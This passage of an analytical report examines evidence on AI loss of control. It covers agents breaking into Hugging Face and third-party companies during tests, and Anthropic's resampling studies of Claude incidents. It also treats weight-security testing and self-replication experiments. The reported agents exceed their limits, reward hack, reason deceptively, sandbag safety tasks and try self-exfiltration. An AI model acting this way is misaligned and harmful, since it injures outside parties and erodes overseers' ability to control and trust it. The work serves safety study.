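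Both steps belong to the first link of the chain, acting outside limits. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on a test, not to free themselves or take their own weights. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI nevertheless treated the case as an early warning of loss of human control, according to Bouke. That seems fair, because the attack went unnoticed for days, and an agent with a more harmful goal would have had the same access for just as long.

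### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

The developers mainly reply that the conditions were unusual. The testers had switched off safeguards, told the agents to hack something and, in several cases, left the network open by mistake. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case an "outlier scenario". After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

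A hundredfold reduction is a strong result if it holds up, and it fits Ying and colleagues' finding that agents mostly keep to limits they can see. But OpenAI measured it on one benchmark, after the event, and says only that the rate "can" fall that far. The remaining risk also depends on how often break-ins would happen without these protections. If 1% of runs on some kind of task led to a break-in without them, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 break-ins per million runs.

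The point about hacking tasks is weaker, because the behavior started in ordinary tasks. The agents that first tried to get round their network restrictions, in May, had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file. OpenAI later searched its training records and found the same behavior in other everyday tasks. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which its tools didn't let it set, so it gave itself administrator rights on its machine and changed the time, and it received a reward for this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Bouke's list also includes agents that posted users' images to public hosting sites during training, and an agent in an internal test that uploaded files so that it could cite them.

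The problems that triggered the agents' behaviour (missing files, dead links and tools that lack a needed function) are also common in ordinary work, although the hacking test made the result far more serious. This is a reason to expect some of this behaviour in ordinary use, but training runs differ from ordinary use, and customers' agents have protections that these agents lacked.

A rogue deployment could also happen entirely inside an AI company, without involving ordinary customers. Developers run their newest and most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The Hugging Face case is a direct observation of this setting, because it involved an internal research model running in its developer's research environment under safeguards the developer had chosen.

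Because the networks were open, the incidents are a poor guide to how often an attempt would succeed on a well-secured network. But leaving them open was a real mistake, made by specialist testers who knew they were handling models with strong hacking skills. Customers who give an agent access to their email, code and cloud accounts will make mistakes too. The agent that deleted the production database only needed permission to change it, and the incident involved no hacking task or faulty sandbox.

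## Can a real incident be rerun as an experiment?

Investigators who have the full record of a run can put the AI model back at the moment before a harmful act, change one detail and let it continue. This lets them test whether the detail affected what the agent did, which a single incident can't show on its own. Anthropic used this method on incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests.

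### The four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, the testing firm involved in several other developers' incidents, built the exercises. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue, and set no limits on where Claude could search.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it then broke into an outside party's machine. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its fictional target and then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

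Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The last case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target shut down partway through, the model searched for it online and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

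### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. If that is right, the incidents are mainly evidence about badly configured test networks, and only weakly about what a model will do when it knows its target is real.

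A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the original claim. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

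In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, treated 72% as simulated, and ignored the question for the other 27%. The research model also did worse in context, recognising 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy recognised 66%.

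This gap probably overstates the bias. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, which is a fair reason to discount any single sign that its environment was real. But that reason weakens as the signs accumulate, and Mythos 5's run lasted for 1,881 actions. Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask whether their actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, the copies acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, they acknowledged it in almost none. An unbiased reader of the same evidence should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility as the run went on.

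Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%). Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### How resampling works

A language model carries only the text so far from one step of a run to the next, so anyone with that text and the model's weights can restore the run at any point. In resampling, investigators cut the record at a chosen action and have the same model continue from there many times. They do this both with the record unchanged, as a control, and with one thing in it edited, such as a server's reply, and compare how often the harmful act follows.

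Anthropic could not run these continuations on the real internet. When a continuation lasted more than one step, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems. An AI grader then judged whether the model being tested had taken the action in question.

The table gives the share of reruns in which each model went ahead. "Going ahead" means something different for each model, so the figures can be compared only within the same model.

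| Model and starting point | What Anthropic changed | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
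| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| | Put a neutral sentence into its reasoning | 86% |
| | Put in a sentence saying that the situation was real | 0% |

### What changed the models' behaviour

With the added signs of reality, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. If an honest belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The belief still mattered, because the model dropped its original plan when told plainly that the host was real. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload its package. It seems to have needed near-certainty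 of real harm before it would stop, which fits Anthropic's description of it as reckless.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, and when asked, it usually answered that it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real therefore had no visible effect, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference. In most of the reruns where it still went ahead after the notice, it only read public pages or user data. More serious acts, such as changing data or trying to bypass a login, fell from 21% of reruns to 2%.

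The percentages for Opus 4.7 are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 reruns of each version. If so, the notice lowered the rate by 28 to 64 percentage points (95% confidence interval), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The null result for the business record is less certain, because a true change of 15 points could easily go undetected in 48 reruns.

The research model's reruns matter most for interpreting an incident. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment of recognition, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had this chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, and the stretches were independent, it would take about 120 actions before it was more likely than not to have stopped. If the stretches are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely.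 Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Adding the neutral sentence to the model's reasoning raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so added words can change a model's behaviour even when they favour neither side. The effect of the sentence about reality is therefore better measured from 14% than from 5.5%.

Giving the research model a way to stop had a larger effect. In one version, the instructions offered a command that ended the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun of that version, the model gave up within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. This command is the safe stop from Bouke's model. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to use a safe stop, but it was broken.

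The timing of a reminder also mattered. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A rule given at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore offer less protection than a short test suggests, even if the agent can still see it.

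### Rebuilding the incident from the beginning

That momentum also complicates resampling. The reruns began after Mythos 5 had already left its intended environment, so it may have misbehaved partly because the record showed it misbehaving. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that started with no record of earlier misbehaviour. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the exercises could be solved only by going outside the stated scope.

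Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Severe acts included breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software and deceiving a person. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 12%.

Anthropic ran two other kinds of simulation. The first used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or crossing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on these tasks, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models attacked, but the variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack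 attacked in 38% of runs.

The problem with all of these results is that the models often correctly described their situation as a simulation. In the capture-the-flag test, every run with a severely harmful act included some statement that the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

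Two kinds of model could produce this record. One does harmful things only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt. The other reaches that conclusion whenever its task requires harm, whether or not it is true. They would behave alike in the simulation but differently on the real internet, so rerunning the same simulation can't distinguish them. A more convincing simulation would help, but Anthropic finds these hard to build, partly because messages that are supposed to come from people read as if an AI wrote them. The newer models' results are still encouraging, because those models concluded less often that they were in a simulation and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

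AISI partly got around the problem when it studied Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated replications the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model that was sure nobody could be hurt shouldn't give that answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method as either letting the model continue or asking it about harm, so the copy that acknowledged the harm may not be the copy that attacked.

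AISI and Anthropic also got different results when they made clear that the target was real. According to The Indian Express, AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the run to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. In Anthropic's reruns, a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original attack completely. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the incidents were different. Placement may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the latest server reply, and its experiment with reminders suggests that a warning works best there.

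### Six runs out of how many?

Experiments like these show what changes a model's behaviour, but a threat chain also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic's first review found six runs with a break-in among 141,006:

6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.000043, or about 4 in 100,000

This rate understates the chance that Claude will attack an outsider when it gets the opportunity. Anthropic selected these runs because it thought Claude could have obtained internet access in them. A better estimate would count only the runs in which the connection was actually open and the task resembled those in the incidents. The number of such runs is unknown, but it must be far smaller. If it were 6,000, the rate would be 0.1%. With 600 runs it would be 1%, and with 60 it would be 10%.

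AISI's incident shows how much a rate can depend on which runs are counted. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8%), about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. Part of the difference is because AISI included actions that fell short of a break-in. But much of it probably comes from leaving out runs in which agents had no opportunity to take such actions.

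The reruns of Opus 4.7 start later, at a moment when the model has already found a real company it can reach. From there, it went ahead 69% of the time. The three rates are compatible because each applies to a point where more has already gone wrong. A forecaster modeling a threat chain could multiply the 69% by the chance of reaching that moment, but nobody has measured that chance.

The six runs are also not independent, because in four of them Opus 4.7 did the same exercise and attacked the same company. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, but adding it to the fraction would be wrong because it came from a set of transcripts that the first search missed.

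That miss led Anthropic to search much more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes the numerator more trustworthy but doesn't supply the missing denominator. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts can't serve as one, because a web address in a transcript doesn't mean the model could connect to it. Finding all four known cases is also a fairly weak test of the search. A method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic knew about these cases before it designed the search. There is also some reason to worry about using an AI reviewer, because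 Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of its other monitors to judge the activity permitted.

The scan also covers only Anthropic's own records. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, says in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking by AI is. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in the first three incidents and reached two, neither of which had detected the break-in.

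### How close is this to a randomised trial?

Resampling measures the effect of a piece of evidence on a model as well as a trial does, and in some ways better, because both sets of reruns start from exactly the same state. That state also comes from a real incident, unlike the starting state of a purpose-built test. But the continuations take place in made-up surroundings, so the results are grade 3 evidence, even though the incident itself is grade 4.

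Results from these reruns may not generalise. The laboratory trial averaged over 153 people, whereas all the reruns of an incident continue a single run by a single model. Investigators also chose runs in which something had gone wrong and restarted them just before it did, so high rates of misbehaviour are to be expected. The measured rate at any one moment also depends on the scoring. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 45% of reruns went ahead on one of Anthropic's measures and about 77% on another.

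The choice of incident can also change which model looks safer. Anthropic gave other models the same records to see what they would do next. At Mythos 5's decision point, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. At the research model's decision point, Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75%, but Opus 5 almost always went ahead. These reruns lasted only one step and made each model continue from another model's actions, so Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave.

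Models differed more in reruns of AISI's incident. When Anthropic replayed it from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers.

Anthropic came closest to a trial of misalignment itself when it took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and compared two ways of finishing its training. One branch got more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they couldn't be done. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, that branch averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Unlike resampling, this method varies the model and not just its surroundings. However,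 there was only one model in each branch, and the scores come from simulations.

Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It chose the moments, edits and graders, and it has an interest in how the incidents look. In its favour, it gave up a more flattering explanation within six weeks and published the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can check its reading of that transcript, but they can't repeat the reruns without access to the model, which Anthropic restricts. AISI does have access, and AISI (2026) describes the two organisations' investigations as independent. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 justified its attacks with bad reasoning. But AISI was studying an incident from its own tests, so it also had a stake in the findings.

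METR was due to provide a more independent check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Unless extended, the agreement would have ended by about early November. METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents as of 23 November 2026, but the list also omits the August investigation of OpenAI's agents, so a report could have appeared elsewhere. METR could use the transcripts to look at runs in which Claude had the same opportunity and didn't take it, which are needed to calculate how often Claude does take it.

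## Would penetration tests show whether an AI could steal its own weights?

In the 2026 incidents, agents broke into other organisations' systems, but nobody has reported that any of them took its own weights. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question for risks from misaligned AI is whether a model could copy its weights to a server that its developer doesn't control.

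A developer that notices a problem with a model on its own servers can stop the model and limit further harm. If a copy runs elsewhere, the developer needs whoever manages those machines to cooperate, and they may not. Leike thought such an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

Leike wrote that the best models of 2023 were still "pretty bad" at dangerous tasks like stealing their own weights. By July 2026, agents were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face. Leike also assumed that a model would have to win over an employee or find a security flaw to reach its weights, but agents inside AI companies now often run with the permissions of the employee who started them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

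### The parts of a theft

To steal its own weights, an AI would have to reach them, move a very large file and get it running somewhere else. The laboratory's security matters most for the first two steps and hardly at all for the third.

| Part | What depends on the laboratory | What depends on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Who has access, and how well the servers that hold the weights are separated from the rest | Its skill, and the permissions it already has |
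| Moving the file | Limits on outgoing data, rules on where the file can be stored, alarms | Its patience and its ability to avoid notice |
| Running it elsewhere | Almost nothing once the file has left | Finding suitable hardware and getting the software to work |

Reaching the weights is a different problem from escaping a sandbox. After the Hugging Face attack, *But have the weights left the server* (2026) argued that OpenAI should have to show that no copy of the model was running elsewhere, and that companies should have to do the same after every escape. Several commenters thought a theft unlikely. The machine where an agent runs its code is probably separate from the better-protected one that holds the weights, so breaking out of the first brings the agent little closer to the second. One commenter concluded that the attack had barely changed the odds of a theft.

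That goes too far, because OpenAI later found that agents had also taken control of part of its research infrastructure. The separation is plausible, but the commenters mostly assumed it, and outsiders can't check it.

The size of the weights file makes it hard to move. Anthropic says its weights take up multiple terabytes, and it limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 18 days, which would give defenders a long time to notice.

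Leike expected the last part to be easier, since far more people can run a model than could steal one from a laboratory. Experiments can test this part separately by copying weights that are already available.

An AI might also get much of what it wants without stealing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. If an AI gained that kind of access to its own model, it could start a rogue deployment inside the company, and a test that only checked whether the weights had left would miss it.

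### What a penetration test yields

Leike wanted developers to test whether a model could persuade real engineers and find bugs in the software protecting "the lab's actual servers". A penetration test comes close to this. The company authorises a person, or instructs an AI, to attack its real systems and try to reach a target. A dummy file of the same size can stand in for the weights, so nothing dangerous gets out if the attack works.

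A penetration test produces a real outcome because the attacker faces the company's actual defences, including the same permissions, alarms and busy staff that a thief would face. The company can repeat the test whenever its defences change.

In Bouke's terms, a penetration test measures the boundary yield but not the attempt rate. If an AI succeeded when instructed to steal its weights, that would be grade 2 evidence, though better than most grade 2 evidence because the defences would be real. If a human succeeded, that would be evidence only about the defences.

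### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights. According to a summary by Irregular, it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, and the firm built the misconfigured tests behind several of the 2026 incidents.

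The RAND report defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as enough for advanced crime syndicates or insider threats. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. The measures recommended for each level are based on judgements of what would stop that class of attacker, so a company could adopt all of them and still fail a penetration test.

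RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to the methods that make AI systems better. It lists 44 kinds of attack and five levels of its own. Some secret methods can leak in a brief conversation, so the limits on outgoing data that protect a huge file do little to protect them. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

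The nearest thing to a public test result is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that such a rating suggests the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the assessors tried to break in or only reviewed the companies' defences.

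Anthropic responded that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and needs more investment. It has moved dozens of employees to security work and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI told reporters that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

### What the companies publish

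Companies now disclose more about their defences, but almost nothing about how well those defences work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced stronger protection for weights, starting with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including a second employee's approval for access to weights and a block on unapproved software. The controls are designed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

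The August report kept those exclusions and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar, according to a security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Companies differ even on basic controls. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic required two people to approve access to weights, and Google DeepMind planned to. 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

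In February, Anthropic rated its own weight security as a "weak" mitigating factor against self-exfiltration by Claude Opus 4.6. It relied more on three arguments it rated "moderate": that the model probably had no hidden goal that would make it try, that monitoring would probably catch a failed attempt, and that an escaped copy would have relatively little scope to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also suggested that the benefit of catching a model trying to escape arguably outweighed the damage from one that succeeded.

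In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop its models from stealing their own weights in future. He also rejected the argument that the harm would be limited, at least for an unreleased internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. His scepticism about detection seems justified, because Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts.

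No AI company appears to have published how often testers have tried to reach its weights or how often they have succeeded. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its agents, and the 26-page report on the weaknesses went to Anthropic and, in redacted form, to some METR staff. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

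Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a successful test could help thieves. Anthropic cites public safety for several of its redactions. According to ai.rud.is, the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which six. Anthropic also left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report, partly to keep them out of training data, where a future model could learn about them. None of these safety reasons is a strong argument for withholding a bare count of attempts and successes. Companies also have a commercial interest in hiding failures.

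### Twenty failures in a row

Suppose a company did announce that testers had made 20 independent attempts to reach its weights, and that all 20 had failed. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Twenty failed attempts in 20 tests are therefore still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would require 299 failures in a row, and bringing it below 0.1% would require 2,995.

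Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than this, because one team's attempts aren't independent. Its members share training, tools and blind spots, so a team that overlooks a weakness once will probably overlook it again. The earlier formula for the effective sample size of repeated model runs gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If ρ, the correlation between one team's attempts, is 0.5, its 20 attempts count as about two independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 14% to about 79%. If four teams make five attempts each, the 20 attempts count as nearly seven, and the limit is about 36%. Hiring more teams therefore helps much more than paying one team to keep trying. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since estimating ρ would require the results that companies don't publish.

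Using AI attackers would make hundreds of attempts affordable, but copies of one model are likely to share even more blind spots than members of a human team do.

Companies normally put some systems and methods off limits in penetration tests, and even a thousand failed attempts within those rules are no evidence about a weakness outside them. Results also go out of date. If an attempt succeeds, the company presumably fixes the weakness, so the result describes defences that no longer exist. Results from failed attempts go out of date too, because developers keep adding computing sites from different providers, some with less mature security than others.

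### Would an AI do better or worse than the testers?

Even if skilled people repeatedly failed to steal the weights, an AI might still succeed, because an outside tester has to break in first and an agent may start with access. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents' activity only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and there is no suggestion that the agents went near any weights. But Anthropic's weight protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, which it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An agent working with such a person's permissions would fit that definition.

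AI agents can also work faster and in larger numbers than a team of testers. A company that hires five testers for two weeks isn't testing its defences against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents.

A successful human attack doesn't show that an AI could do the same, either. People can be more patient and can meet employees in person. METR's spring assessment found that agents were much weaker at tasks where they couldn't make many small attempts and learn from the results. Stealing weights is such a task, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm. But the assessment covered February and March 2026, and the models have improved since.

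The obvious solution is to use an AI as the attacker, starting with the permissions that agents normally have inside the company. If it succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the defences are inadequate. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, the model may have refused part of the job, and a misaligned model would have a reason to fail on purpose. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research, which shows that a model can underperform on this sort of assignment, whatever the cause.

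Leike pointed out that tighter security makes theft harder, but also means that any model that does succeed will be more capable and can do more harm. A low success rate in tests therefore isn't enough to show that the overall risk is low.

### Weights that people have taken

People have leaked model weights before. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee at one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of the French company's models. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI technology, though those files contained trade secrets rather than a model's weights.

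These people misused access that someone had given them, or passed on a file that others had received legitimately. None of them had to defeat the kind of defences that now surround the best closed models. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how well a laboratory would resist an outside attack, but they are a fairly good reason to worry about agents that inherit an employee's permissions.

The public record is also biased towards thefts that get noticed. The two leaks of weights became known because someone shared the files. A spy would keep quiet, and SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that an advanced attacker can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. According to ynet, the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence that they haven't.

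Instead of stealing a model's weights, people who want its abilities can train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The firms may have chosen distillation because stealing weights is too difficult, or because distillation is cheap. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

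### What a more informative test would report

A useful report on a penetration test would give the number of attempts and separate teams, each attacker's starting access, what was off limits, and how far each attempt got. If three attempts in 20 reached the dummy file but none moved it, that would point to a different weakness than if all 20 never got near it. Testing people and an instructed AI against the same defences would give the first direct evidence of how well results for one apply to the other.

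The most valuable addition would be how often defenders noticed a failed attempt and stopped the attacker. Let d be the chance of this after each failure. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it, and the chances stay constant, its overall chance of success is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the attacker after each failure (d), the attacker eventually succeeds about 2% of the time. If d is only 5%, it succeeds about 17% of the time. Anthropic thought in February that its monitoring would "more likely than not" detect a failed attempt. But detection counts toward d only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's alarm in June would not have counted, because staff let the run continue.

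A company could publish all of these figures without describing a single weakness, or let an outside evaluator confirm them.

There are no field outcomes for self-exfiltration yet. The best public evidence that an AI would attempt it is grade 3, from built tests such as the one Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* reports that the model found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, and in 2% of cases tried to copy what it took to be its weights over the new model. The weights were fake, and no real laboratory's defences protected them. The evidence on whether an AI could get past such defences is still grade 1, expert judgement.

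## Could an AI copy itself onto other machines and keep running?

An AI model whose weights are already public can replicate by getting a working copy running on somebody else's machine, without having to steal the weights from a laboratory. Several teams have tested this since late 2024. In each of the main experiments they told the agent to do it, so the results are grade 2 evidence. The results also mostly measure whether a copy starts, while loss of control would require copies that keep running when people try to remove them.

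### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The first widely noticed result came from Fudan University in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents built on two open models to make separate, running copies of themselves. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and the one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine of ten, though with so few trials the difference could easily be luck. The agents planned the copying and dealt with obstacles by themselves, but they already had access to the machine and nobody was defending it. Both success rates are therefore upper bounds on how often the same agents could have copied themselves onto a stranger's computer.

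In March 2025 the Fudan team extended the test to 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations missed this ability because they tested only parts of the task.

In the same year, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on RepliBench and judged, more reassuringly, that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. RepliBench's 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, taking model weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping those copies running for a long time. The models did well at tasks such as dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies and to keep their access.

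RepliBench gave the agents separate exercises, so an agent that failed one did not start the next at a disadvantage. The scoring could also be generous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Under that rule, a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass a task about half the time. AISI warns that passing every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate itself.

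The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Fudan agents only had to do an easy version of one of the four things RepliBench tests, and they did it from start to finish.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous abilities of AI agents, tested the break-in as well. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each agent got the address of a target server, ordinary command-line tools and a set of model weights. It had to find a flaw in the server, take control of it, transfer the weights there and start the model. The results below leave out runs in which the agent refused.

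| Agent | Model it had to install | Took control of the target | New copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models could already break into these targets in 2025, and they have since improved at the steps that follow a break-in. But Claude had no access to its own weights, so its results measure whether it can install another developer's model. If Claude did this on its own initiative, it would leave behind a Qwen agent. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, and it is small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models.

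Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to about 72%. The lower figure fits a scenario in which a criminal uses the model, because the criminal would run into the refusals. If the AI itself had decided to replicate, it would presumably not refuse its own plan, so the figure that excludes refusals fits better.

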